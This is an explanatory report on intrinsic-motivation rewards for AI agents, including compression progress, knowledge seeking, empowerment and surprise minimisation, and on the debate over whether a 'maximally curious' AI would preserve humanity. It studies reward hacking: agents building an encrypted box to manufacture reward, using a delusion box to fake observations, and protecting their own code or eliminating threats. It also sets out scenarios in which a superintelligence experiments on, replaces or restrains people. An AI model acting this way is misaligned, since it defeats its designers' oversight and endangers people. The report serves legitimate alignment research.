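His other caveat is that humans and many animals discount hyperbolically, valuing a reward r after t steps at roughly r/(1 + t). Suppose someone can have 10 bits of progress at one moment or 15 bits a step later. Five steps before the smaller reward, the larger one is worth more to them, at 2.1 against 1.7. When the smaller one is available immediately, it is worth more, at 10 against 7.5. An agent with a constant γ never reverses its preference in this way. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer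 art that limits how fast they can take it in, even if it offers less in total. Hyperbolic discounting may explain some human tastes, but it wouldn't keep an artificial agent away from the box, since a box that reveals keys quickly suits an impatient agent.

Schmidhuber built a system in 1997 that limits manufactured rewards in another way. Two modules propose experiments, in the form of programs, and bet on the results. Each bet transfers reward from the loser to the winner, so the modules can't increase their total reward. A module that secretly had the key to an encrypted stream could win a bet about it, but its opponent could refuse such bets in future.

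Schmidhuber has since revised the theory. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) object that earlier measures show how much an agent has learned only after it has made the effort. They define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort.

In their framework, the agent adds a new object to its compressed history. The object may be random or contain patterns of its own. They are most interested in objects that let the agent shorten its description of what it has already stored. A revealed key is exactly such an object, because it is a random string that can't itself be compressed but lets the agent compress a million stored bits to almost nothing.

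They then plot the length of the shortest description of some data against the computing time allowed. A sudden drop in this curve is a discovery. For an encrypted stream, the curve stays flat until there is enough time to try an astronomical number of keys. Once the agent has the key, the curve drops almost immediately.

Their main theorem concerns stagnation, the gap in bits of model complexity since the last drop. Apart from smaller terms, each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance of another drop, so after ten bits the chance is about one in a thousand. This holds whether the data come from a distribution that favours short strings or one that favours short programs, though there is more hope of large discoveries with the second. If the distribution also penalises long running times, the theory predicts almost no further progress.

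To see whether this pattern appears at realistic running times, they ran every program up to a set length in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The systems had about 34 million, 120 million and 2.3 billion programs. In all three, the longer the stagnation, the less progress remained on average.

The practical advice is to spend effort on whatever has yielded progress most recently. An agent that followed it would soon give up on a single encrypted stream, but would keep working on a device that reveals a key in every cycle, because the device would always have yielded recent progress. The theorem doesn't determine what such an agent should do. It assumes that data come at random from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent that builds the device already knows that a short description exists.

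Herrmann and Schmidhuber also want a system that generates its own data and learns from it without human filtering or hand-made curricula. Looks's weights are human guidance of this kind, so a designer who insists on full autonomy would have to give up the most direct way of excluding the box.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Other researchers reward an idealised agent for knowledge rather than compression. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans perfectly. AIXI needs someone else to supply its rewards, so Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) replaced them with a drive to gain knowledge.

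Such an agent gives each hypothesis ν about its environment a weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. Its overall prediction for an observation e is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two ways to turn this into a reward. For a single step, they amount to:

entropy-seeking value = −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

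information-seeking value = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

In the lower formula, the inner sum runs over observations and the outer sum over hypotheses. The entropy-seeking value measures how unsure the agent is about what it will see, while the information-seeking value measures how much the hypotheses disagree about what it will see. *AIXIjs* (2017) derives step by step that this disagreement equals the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

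Suppose a room has a lever and a screen. The lever lights the same lamp every time, either red or green, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The screen shows one of eight colours at random, and the agent knows this. Before the first pull, the lever is worth 1 bit under both formulas. The screen is worth 3 bits to the entropy seeker and nothing to the information seeker. The entropy seeker will therefore watch the screen forever, while the information seeker will pull the lever once and then have nothing left to learn.

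The two formulas agree in deterministic environments, but in stochastic ones noise distracts the entropy seeker, as Leike and Hutter confirm. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents the information-seeking agent, which was designed for stochastic environments, and shows that it doesn't treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never leave. In a later gridworld demonstration, entropy seekers got stuck at a tile that produced random observations, while the information seeker ignored it and explored normally.

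The entropy seeker also has a strong incentive to change its environment. If it can replace the eight-colour screen with one that shows 1,024 colours at random, its reward rises from 3 bits a step to 10, and a larger screen would raise it further. The information seeker gains nothing from either screen.

### How far the cap on information gain reaches

Unlike compression progress, information gain about fixed rules can't add up to more than the agent's starting uncertainty, as Lidayan and colleagues noted. For a knowledge seeker, that uncertainty is the entropy of its initial weights. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses can gain at most 10 bits in any run.

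Individual gains can be negative. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives the example of a language model that retrieves a misleading document and becomes less certain. If an agent's confidence in one of two hypotheses falls from 90 per cent to 50, it loses 0.53 bits, which it can later regain. The cap still holds as long as losses are subtracted from gains.

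The cap is finite only if the agent's initial uncertainty (the entropy of its prior) is finite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) notes that keeping the total finite over an unlimited future requires either a finite-entropy prior or discounting. AIXI's prior over all computable environments has infinite entropy, so an agent that starts with it has no finite cap on its undiscounted total.

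The encrypted box is much less attractive under this reward. If the agent knows that the device draws each key at random, both the stream and the key are noise and earn no reward. If the key is instead a fixed fact about the device, learning it earns at most 256 bits, which count towards the agent's limited total. An ideal reasoner would work out the key from the encrypted stream, so revealing it would earn no further reward.

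The cap therefore removes the incentive to keep producing novelty forever, but it leaves a narrower incentive to change things to learn about them. Suppose an agent has 10 bits of uncertainty about a door. It can resolve 6 by watching people use the door, but the other 4 only by taking it apart. The agent will take the door apart, and once it knows how the door works, it has no reason to reassemble it. It may also build a pattern generator if it is unsure how one would behave, but not a second identical one.

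As with the die throws, the cap disappears if the designer rewards knowledge of the current state of the world. An agent rewarded for knowing where every object in a room is could keep earning reward by rearranging the objects at random and looking again.

### The delusion box

An agent might not need to change its room if it can change what it sees. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At every step the agent can give the box a program that rewrites its observations before they reach it. They ask which of four idealised agents would use the box:

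| Agent | What it wants | What it would do with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A high reward signal | Set the signal permanently to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that satisfy a goal | Display those observations, if this is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Display a sequence it can easily predict |
| Knowledge seeker | To rule out as many possible environments as it can | Avoid constant use |

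They calculate how sure the reinforcement learner must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let P be that probability and r̄ the average reward from ignoring the box when it exists, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the agent must be more than 67 per cent sure.

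The knowledge seeker gains little from the box because it wrote the program that produces the display. Watching the display can teach it that the box exists, but not what the environment behind the box is like. To rule out more environments, it has to observe the real one. Ring and Orseau claim only that it won't use the box *consistently*, so it may still try the box.

Their argument applies to an optimal agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Their knowledge seeker chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its observations, which works in their setting because every environment is a deterministic program. In a world with real noise, such an agent could ignore the delusion box and still watch static indefinitely.

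None of the four agents seeks compression progress. An agent that did could easily build Yudkowsky's device in the delusion box. It could program the box to take sensor noise as a key, display zeros encrypted with that key, and then display the key. The agent would get its reward without changing the room.

An agent that can delude itself may still have a reason to change its surroundings. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can alter or delete the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can then get full reward as long as its code survives, so its best policy is to protect that code. They suggest that a goal seeker might first look for a safe state, for example by hiding or eliminating threats, and then use the box. They argue that the knowledge seeker would keep seeking knowledge, but more cautiously.

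Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though formal, are not complete proofs. He also considers the knowledge seeker too specialised to be a general solution, because it values only what it will know at one distant moment and people will want agents that do other things.

Hibbard's alternative is to have the agent learn a model of the world and judge outcomes by the state of that model instead of by raw observations. If the agent's task is to keep a dog healthy, a fake picture of a healthy dog doesn't help, because the agent's model includes where the picture came from. Hibbard gives two worked examples but no general proof. The designer also has to know enough about the world in advance to specify what the agent should look for in its model.

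*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) adds that the method needs an accurate model. A model so inaccurate that the agent mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is a more urgent problem than self-delusion. To build the model, the paper proposes an initial training phase in which a separate objective drives exploration, but it predicts that many agents will need some of that exploration throughout their lives. Ending the phase would remove any incentive to manufacture novelty, but the agent would also give up open-ended learning.

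### From the best policy to a trained one

Arguments like this work well for refuting claims about what a reward favours most. To show that compression progress doesn't favour science above everything else, Yudkowsky needed only one activity that yields more reward. He didn't need to show that the box is the best possible policy, or that any existing robot could build it.

These thought experiments are much weaker as predictions of what training will produce, because agents that always find the best policy are usually impossible to build. Schmidhuber uses AIXI to define the ideal action selector for his theory, and notes that no computer could run it in finite time. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge seeker by making guesses that eventually settle on the right action. But nobody can generally tell when the guesses have settled, so this doesn't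 provide a usable training method.

Ordinary training also can't reinforce a behaviour until the agent has tried it. If building an encryption device takes 30 correct actions in a row, with ten options at each step, an agent acting at random would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and a half-built device would give it no reward to learn from. The agent is far more likely to find a flickering screen or a switch it can flip, and training may then settle on that. An agent that already understands ciphers and can plan ahead wouldn't depend on luck, so the encrypted box is a more realistic concern for capable planners than for the simple learners in most experiments.

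## The dispute over whether a curious AI would preserve humanity

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safety measure for very capable AI. When he launched the company xAI in July 2023, he said its AI should be "maximally curious", arguing that such an AI would want humanity to continue. He and his critics are arguing about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, which nobody has built. The closest measurements come from experiments on simulated users.

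### Musk's case

Musk's central claim is that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together were probably less interesting than people. If so, an AI trying to understand the universe would have a reason to keep people in it.

Scott Alexander quotes Musk at greater length in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a blog post on Astral Codex Ten. Musk would have preferred to pause work on superintelligence, but didn't think a pause was realistic. He also distrusted the alternative of programming an AI with morality, because someone has to decide whose morality to use. And he feared that an AI taught to be good also learns what its opposite would be like, and could turn into it. This is known as the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in the Super Mario games.

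Musk gave a fuller version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it is curious, and that it would be curious about where humanity is going, among other things. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the AI wouldn't prefer whatever it could turn people into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

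Musk called it foolish to expect control over machines with a million times more intelligence than all living things, and said his hopes for a curious AI were "only probabilities". He compared humanity to chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but have given protected areas. In an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, published in Chinese by 钛媒体 as *马斯克最新访谈*, he repeated that a curious AI would want to foster humanity and see what it becomes. He added that a superintelligence probably wouldn't care about ruling people.

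By December 2026 Musk was also recommending a different goal. In an interview with *Tablet* magazine, translated in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he praised the idea of an AI that maximises the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This resembles empowerment, except that the AI would count people's options instead of its own, and people wouldn't have to be interesting to benefit. He also wanted to instil freedom of thought and speech in AI, which means choosing values for it, as he had hoped to avoid doing in 2023.

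### Being studied is not the same as being protected

Alexander first objects that scientific interest in fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He argues that an AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn what they do and could then move on to other experiments. He notes that researchers have built colonies of contented rats and then gone back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

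The chimpanzee comparison has the same weakness. People protect chimpanzees largely because some people care about them, and curiosity has also led people to keep chimpanzees in laboratories.

Musk's view has some support, because interference can spoil an observation. A biologist who wants to know how wild animals behave has to keep out of their way, and an AI that wanted to know how a free civilisation develops would have to leave one free. This is the best reason to expect a curious AI to leave people alone. But it applies only to as many people as the AI needs to watch undisturbed, and the AI might be able to learn some things about people only by experimenting on them, as with the door that an agent had to take apart.

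Alexander doubts that a curious AI would need living people for long. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals and run large numbers of simplified simulations. This assumes that a scan captures enough to reproduce what the AI wants to know. If the simulations leave out something important, the originals are still worth keeping. An AI unsure what it might want to learn later also has a reason not to destroy what it can't restore.

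### Better uses for the same matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who raised the encrypted-box objection, and Nate Soares also dispute the argument that a curious AI would preserve people because they are interesting. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept for the sake of argument that an AI has some drive towards interesting things and that people interest it. They reply that the AI could still find far more interesting uses for the matter and energy that people need. It might build other minds to study, but the most fascinating minds it could build would almost never be human.

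The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues similarly in his reply to the February interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He says that being more interesting than rocks isn't enough to protect humans when the AI can choose among all possible arrangements, and that if robots are dull because they are identical, the AI can make them different.

Musk's answer about the small number of extra robots is still somewhat persuasive, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Whether using so little energy would save people depends on how much the AI learns from each additional unit of energy. If learning rises in proportion to energy, people are worth keeping only if they provide more learning per unit than the best alternative, however little energy they use. If the AI is running out of different things to build, it learns less from each extra unit,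 and people only have to provide more learning than the least instructive project it would otherwise add. This is roughly Musk's comparison with one more identical robot.

The choice of reward affects which of these cases applies. An agent with a device like the encrypted box can keep making compression progress indefinitely, but the information it can gain about fixed rules is limited. An agent that reaches that limit has nothing left to learn from people either, so its curiosity gives it no reason to preserve them.

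### What "interesting" leaves open

Musk and his critics use "interesting" for several kinds of reward, which would lead an AI to treat people in different ways. The table applies the report's definitions to the disputed outcomes, on the assumption that the AI has no other goal and has enough power to bring about any of these outcomes.

| Outcome for people | Rewards that could favour it | What else would have to be true |
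|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Learning progress | People keep doing new things that the AI can learn to predict; watching them teaches it more than interfering or using their resources for something else |
| Kept as specimens or records | Information gain | Preserved people or records can still answer some of its questions, and keeping them is cheaper than keeping a living society |
| Confined to a routine | Surprise minimisation | Controlling people makes the world more predictable than removing them would |
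| Experimented on | Information gain, learning progress, competence progress | Intervention teaches the AI things, or improves skills, that watching can't; the reward ignores harm |
| Replaced | Prediction error, novelty, learning progress | The AI can build something that brings it more reward: noise for the first two, or an endless supply of solvable puzzles for learning progress |
| Restrained or removed | Empowerment | People interfere with the AI's control more than they add to what it can do |

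Learning progress is the reward that best matches Musk's hope, since it rewards an AI for watching a civilisation that keeps changing in ways the AI can learn to understand. It also makes people's safety depend on whether the AI can still learn from them. *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Musk told *Tablet* many people resemble video-game shopkeepers, who answer every remark by offering to sell a crossbow. If he were right, an AI rewarded for learning progress would soon learn all it could from talking to those people, though learning to model their brains and bodies could take much longer.

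An empowerment reward doesn't depend on how interesting people are. Unpredictable people make the results of the AI's actions less reliable, so the AI would have a reason to restrict them. It might instead keep people who reliably carried out its instructions, because they would extend what it could do.

xAI's stated mission of understanding the universe is a different goal. Mowshowitz points out that it is easiest to predict where humanity will go if it goes nowhere. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and empties it so that nothing is left to be uncertain about. A reward for having little uncertainty about the present state of the world would favour emptying it, but a learning-progress reward with the before-and-after test would not, because destroying something doesn't improve the AI's predictions of events it has already recorded.

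### Whether training would produce the intended curiosity

Alexander also objects that developers couldn't make a maximally curious AI even if they wanted one. If they rewarded an AI for acting curiously, it might discover Mayan cities in the Guatemalan jungle, send probes to the moons of Neptune and pass every test, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour. The AI might care only about things that already exist, and so forbid people to have children, whose lives would merely complicate its picture of the world. Or it might value complexity as information theory measures it and prefer random noise to people. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have some "superstimulus", something people would find very boring that satisfies the definition better than anything they would recognise as interesting. Noise is a superstimulus for prediction-error rewards, and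 the encrypted box is one for compression progress.

A more careful definition of curiosity might not help, because human curiosity is hard to separate from other human values. People will read a long biography of a composer but skip the chapter on how his piano was strung, although the physics of strings applies far more widely. They care about the composer's friendships and disappointments because they care about their own. To make an AI find the same things interesting, a developer would have to specify much of what people value and then get the AI to adopt it. That is nearly as hard as giving the AI good values directly, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Even a perfect copy of human curiosity would not include kindness, and people are often most curious about wars and crimes.

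Musk could reply that he doesn't need a perfect copy, because an AI curious about a very wide range of things would probably be curious about people too, whatever its exact tastes. Broad curiosity does make some interest in people more likely, but it doesn't determine what the AI would do with them.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the idea that any sufficiently intelligent mind would end up curious. An AI needs to investigate the unknown, but it can decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information, which is how much better its decisions would be if it knew more. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an odd patch of ground hides something worth $1,000, and digging costs $5. Digging brings an average net gain of $5, so the AI digs even if it doesn't enjoy discovery. It can also learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth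 investigating, even when it can't see the benefit in advance.

Such an AI would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a person taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get somewhere, and someone who enjoyed opening them for its own sake might never leave. They think even an AI that started out curious might replace the drive with the more efficient calculation. It would then study people only as long as the results helped with its other goals.

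This argument works against the hope that curiosity will appear by itself, but it is weaker against Musk, who wants developers to build it in deliberately. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about seeking information, though they expect these to differ from human curiosity. Agents trained on intrinsic rewards fit that description. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake might also resist losing that drive, for the same reason that an AI without it would refuse to add it.

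*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* presents xAI's own chatbot, Grok, as a practical warning. It reports that xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. The episode shows that a developer's instruction can have effects nobody wanted, but it is poor evidence about curiosity, because xAI had given Grok a written instruction, not a reward for learning.

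Alexander also rejects Musk's reason for avoiding moral training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he found that it refused to praise Hitler even after a series of harmless requests leading up to that one. He adds that if training did tend to produce opposites, training for curiosity could produce an AI that prefers boring moon dust to interesting cities.

He would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, then order it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI built to be curious above all else would have no reason to obey. Musk answers that nobody will be able to give orders to something vastly more intelligent than humanity, so people can only hope to influence its values. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that people could instead call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

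## Simulation experiments in which agents rebuild their surroundings

Researchers have let agents far simpler than a superintelligence rearrange small simulated worlds. Most of these experiments reward control over the world or order within it, and hardly any reward learning. They show what agents with no task build, clear away or block when an intrinsic reward favours it, but they can't show whether a curious agent would create new things for itself to learn.

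### Counting an agent's options

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it will sense later. The definition treats the agent's actions as messages, the world as a noisy telephone line, and the agent's later sensor readings as what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is the channel capacity of this line, meaning the most bits that can get through reliably:

empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

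Here p(a) is a way of choosing among actions, H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later reading S′, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action A is known. The formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

In a world without chance, the action fully determines the result, so the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent in the middle of an open grid that can step north, south, east or west has four possible outcomes, which gives 2 bits. In a corner, two of the steps hit walls and leave it where it is, so it has three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. Breaking through one of those walls would add a fourth outcome and bring it back to 2 bits, so an agent that can break walls has an incentive to do so.

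If the floor were so slippery that every step led to a random neighbouring cell, the agent would have no empowerment. A dead agent has none either, because all its actions have the same result. Longer plans can lead to more outcomes. Two steps from the middle of an open grid can end in any of nine cells, which gives an empowerment of 3.2 bits.

*Plasticity*, the counterpart of empowerment, measures how much the environment can influence the agent's actions. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and all influence between the two counts as either plasticity or empowerment. An empowerment reward counts only the agent's influence on its environment.

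### Staircases, shafts and bridges

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an empowerment-driven agent in a world of cubes inspired by *Minecraft*. Each cube is empty, full of earth or occupied by the agent. The agent has 12 actions: it can move in four directions, take or place a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. Blocks stay where the agent puts them, even in mid-air.

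The agent looks 15 steps ahead. There are about 15 quadrillion action sequences of that length, too many to check, so the agent samples them. For each of its 12 possible actions, it starts from the state that would follow, tries 1,000 random sequences in an exact copy of the world's rules, and counts the different places where it ends up. It then takes the action with the highest count. Only the agent's own position counts as an outcome, so in this experiment empowerment amounts to mobility.

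Salge and his co-authors gave the same controller three different bodies. Each body had 1,000 turns in a world three cubes long, three wide and eight high, and started on top of five layers of earth.

| Body | What it usually did | Why this gave it more places to go |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs one block at a time | Dug down, then used the blocks to build staircases | It could reach both the upper and the lower levels |
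| Flies | Dug out the central shaft and destroyed the blocks | Blocks only got in its way |
| Can't climb | Mostly stayed where it was | A hole would have trapped it |

The non-climbing agent's score counted every place it could reach by digging, so the agent scored highest by remaining able to dig but never digging.

An earlier report, *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge and Polani, 2013), compares an empowerment-driven agent with one that acts at random. The empowerment-driven agent had built a staircase after about 100 steps, while the random agent left the blocks nearly unchanged. The staircase therefore came from the reward rather than from random movement among loose blocks.

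In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world and killed any agent that stood next to it. The agent started on the smaller side. It usually picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed to the larger side. Nearly all the agents built such a bridge straight away, although the reward had no term for lava, bridges or survival. Death still lowers empowerment, because a dead agent can reach only one place.

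In the third experiment, lava spread across the surface from the opposite corner, advancing every five turns. No agent died in about 50 trials. The most common solution was to put down a block at the level of the lava and stand on it, sometimes on an island one block wide. The next most common was to dig a hole, cover it with a block and excavate tunnels without breaking the ceiling. Other agents stopped the flow with a dam and a trench, usually by adding to blocks they had happened to move earlier. All the agents had the same body and starting position, so the different solutions came only from the random sampling of sequences. The agents in caves ended up with more places to go than those on islands.

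Surprisingly, the agent builds the bridge without planning to, by comparing only the states one step away. Picking up a block already raises its score because more of the sampled sequences then end on the far side. Empowerment makes building much easier because every stage of the bridge raises the agent's score, whereas the encryption device in the earlier thought experiment gave the agent nothing until it was complete.

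Sampling also limits what the agent will attempt. If one random sequence in 1,000 leads to some place, an agent that samples 1,000 sequences has a 63 per cent chance of finding it. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is below 10 per cent. The agent therefore undervalues projects that need a long, exact series of actions, and prefers places it can reach in several ways.

Salge and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of a small world with no randomness, and the agents searched it afresh at every turn, without any training. The experiments are good evidence that empowerment favours building and that a simple search can find what to build, but they don't show whether an agent would build while still learning how its world works. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent with an incomplete model may mistake an unexplored area for a noisy one and avoid it, even if exploring would give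 it more control later. Their sampling method also doesn't work directly in a noisy world.

### A world built for one body

Salge and colleagues also asked what happens when a second agent replaces the builder, which is the same test that distinguishes environment shaping from exploration. A staircase counts as environment shaping because the second agent can still use it.

Whether the successor benefits depends on its body. At each turn of a typical run, the experimenters calculated how much empowerment the other two bodies would have had in the builder's position. The climbing agent's empowerment rose until about turn 700, while the other bodies' empowerment fluctuated and was lower than the climber's in the finished world. Between turns 500 and 600, the climber happened to produce a world that also suited a flying agent. The flying agent's open shaft was also worse for the other bodies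 than for its builder.

The non-climbing agent was an exception. Even in the flat world it preferred, it had less empowerment than the others would have had there, so its body offered fewer options. But the climber and the flyer would each have had less empowerment in that flat world than in the worlds they built themselves.

In 2013 Salge and Polani hoped that a group of such agents would "jointly restructure the world to their common benefit", as insects build a hive. The later experiment supports this only for agents with similar bodies. A climber's staircase helps other climbers but obstructs a flying agent. The builder's reward doesn't include other agents' options, so it gives the builder no reason to take this into account.

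### Keeping the world familiar

A surprise-minimising agent can have a reason to alter its world too. Its reward is

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of the current state s according to a model of the states the agent has already met. The reward is strongly negative for a state the model finds very unlikely, and higher for a familiar one.

Berseth and colleagues tested this in a small version of the game *Tetris*, in which the player fits falling pieces together and complete rows disappear. The board has 40 squares, and the agent's model records how often each square has been full during the current episode. If every square has been full 10 per cent of the time, a full square adds −2.3 to the reward and an empty one adds −0.1. An empty board then gives −4.2 in total and a half-full board gives −48.2, so the agent can avoid the lower reward by clearing rows.

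The model changes with every new state, so an agent may benefit from accepting some surprise now if that leads to less surprise later. The paper gives the example of a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather. The inside of the shelter is unfamiliar at first but hardly changes afterwards.

Berseth and colleagues compared the surprise-minimising agent with two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND. ICM rewards prediction errors, and RND rewards unfamiliar observations. They ran the comparison in *Tetris*, two scenes from the shooting game *Doom*, and a task in which a simulated humanoid had to avoid falling. They also placed the surprise-minimising agent in a haunted house with one safe room.

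| Task | Surprise minimiser | ICM and RND | Did the surprise minimiser change its surroundings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetris* | Near-perfect play, with no losses after 3,000 rounds of training | Built ever more varied patterns, and their scores got worse | Yes, it kept clearing the board |
| *Doom* | Dodged fireballs and shot enemies | Took more damage as training went on | Only by shooting enemies |
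| Haunted house | Reached the safe room only with an added exploration bonus | Not compared | No, it moved somewhere better |
| Humanoid at a cliff edge | Braced itself against the ground | Jumped off | No |
| Humanoid on a treadmill | Jumped forward to stay on | Rolled around | No |
| Humanoid on a pedestal under bombardment | Kept its balance | Jumped off | No |

The agent shaped its environment only in *Tetris* and when shooting in *Doom*. In the other tasks, it protected itself from its surroundings without altering them.

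The haunted house shows that training can fail to teach an agent a behavior that its reward favors. The doors are in different places each time, so the agent encounters extra surprise while it searches for them. In the safe room, it later avoids more surprise than the search added, but it explored too little to discover this until the experimenters added a bonus for visiting new locations.

### Watching an unstable world

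Novelty seekers did badly here partly because these worlds produce novelty by themselves. Pieces keep falling and enemies keep firing, so a novelty seeker could collect its reward by watching, while a surprise minimiser had to act to make what it saw more predictable. Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states each agent met, a measure of how varied and unpredictable they were. In *Tetris* and both *Doom* scenes, RND's entropy was within 1.5 of a random agent's. The surprise minimiser's was lower than the random agent's by 11.9 in *Tetris*, and by 7.3 and 43.1 in the *Doom* scenes.

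Most of the older Atari games in the paper are more stable, and the roles reverse in them. In *Gravitar*, RND raised the entropy by 30.8 over random play, because little happens in that game unless the player acts. The paper reports that RND tended to cause disorder and many flashes on the screen in such games. A novelty seeker therefore has the strongest reason to act on the world when the world doesn't supply enough novelty, as in the robot's fully explored room.

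The surprise minimiser's good play also depended on changes to the games, because the reward otherwise favoured losing early over keeping order. In *Doom*, the agent would have ended each episode as soon as possible to return to a similar starting state, so the experimenters made the player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, it could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower, so they let the episode continue after a lost game, with the old boards still in the agent's memory.

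The designer can also influence what is familiar to the agent by choosing what to put in its memory. When the experimenters filled the memory with pictures of a checkerboard before play began, the agent arranged the *Tetris* pieces to resemble it. Chen (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, added the same type of reward to the task reward in two other games. A small amount helped the agent play new levels of one game, but the agent performed poorly when this reward dominated.

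In *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) put simulated robots on a grid with loose blocks, where they could keep order by building. The robots' score depended only on how accurately they predicted their own sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm copied and mutated the best predictors for 100 generations, so it selected for movement only to the extent that moving made prediction easier.

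The best robots moved blocks in 69 of 140 runs, which covered seven combinations of grid size and numbers of robots and blocks, with 20 runs each. In the other runs they mostly turned on the spot, which also makes the world easy to predict. Building was most common on the smaller grid with as many robots as blocks, where the robots moved blocks in 14 of 20 runs. In 11 of those 14, they changed the type of structure, for example from scattered blocks to pairs.

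Kaiser and Hamann then fixed the robots' predictions in advance. When the robots could score well only with a pair of blocks in front of them, they moved blocks in every run. When the fixed prediction was a block in every visible cell, the blocks ended up in clusters in 80 per cent of runs on the most crowded large grid. The robots built about half the time when they had only a general preference for a predictable world, but built reliably when a designer used the fixed predictions to describe the desired world.

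### The dark-room objection

An agent that wants to avoid surprise may do best by staying in a dark, empty room. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about this because the free-energy principle is a theory that living things act to minimise surprise. Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, objects that an animal wanting less surprise would "stay in a dark room and never come out". Since animals don't do this, he concludes that perception and action must have some further purpose.

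Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what a particular creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that most agents have expectations, some inherited, about the states they should be in. A person expects to have food and water, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising in this sense. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be content in a dark room.

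This reply explains why animals leave dark rooms, but it builds preferences into the meaning of "surprise". An artificial agent that starts with an empty memory has no such preferences. If a dark room is the first thing it sees, the room will soon stop surprising it. The designer could supply expectations, as with the checkerboard and the fixed predictions, but then the reward would no longer come only from the agent's own experience.

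Experiments confirm this problem in agents that minimise surprise. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues put one in a maze where nothing else moved, and it learned to stand still.

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in a world with two rooms. One is empty, and the other has five moving particles, which the agent can stop permanently by tagging them. The agent sees only the area around it. An agent that minimised surprise only in what it could see often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving.

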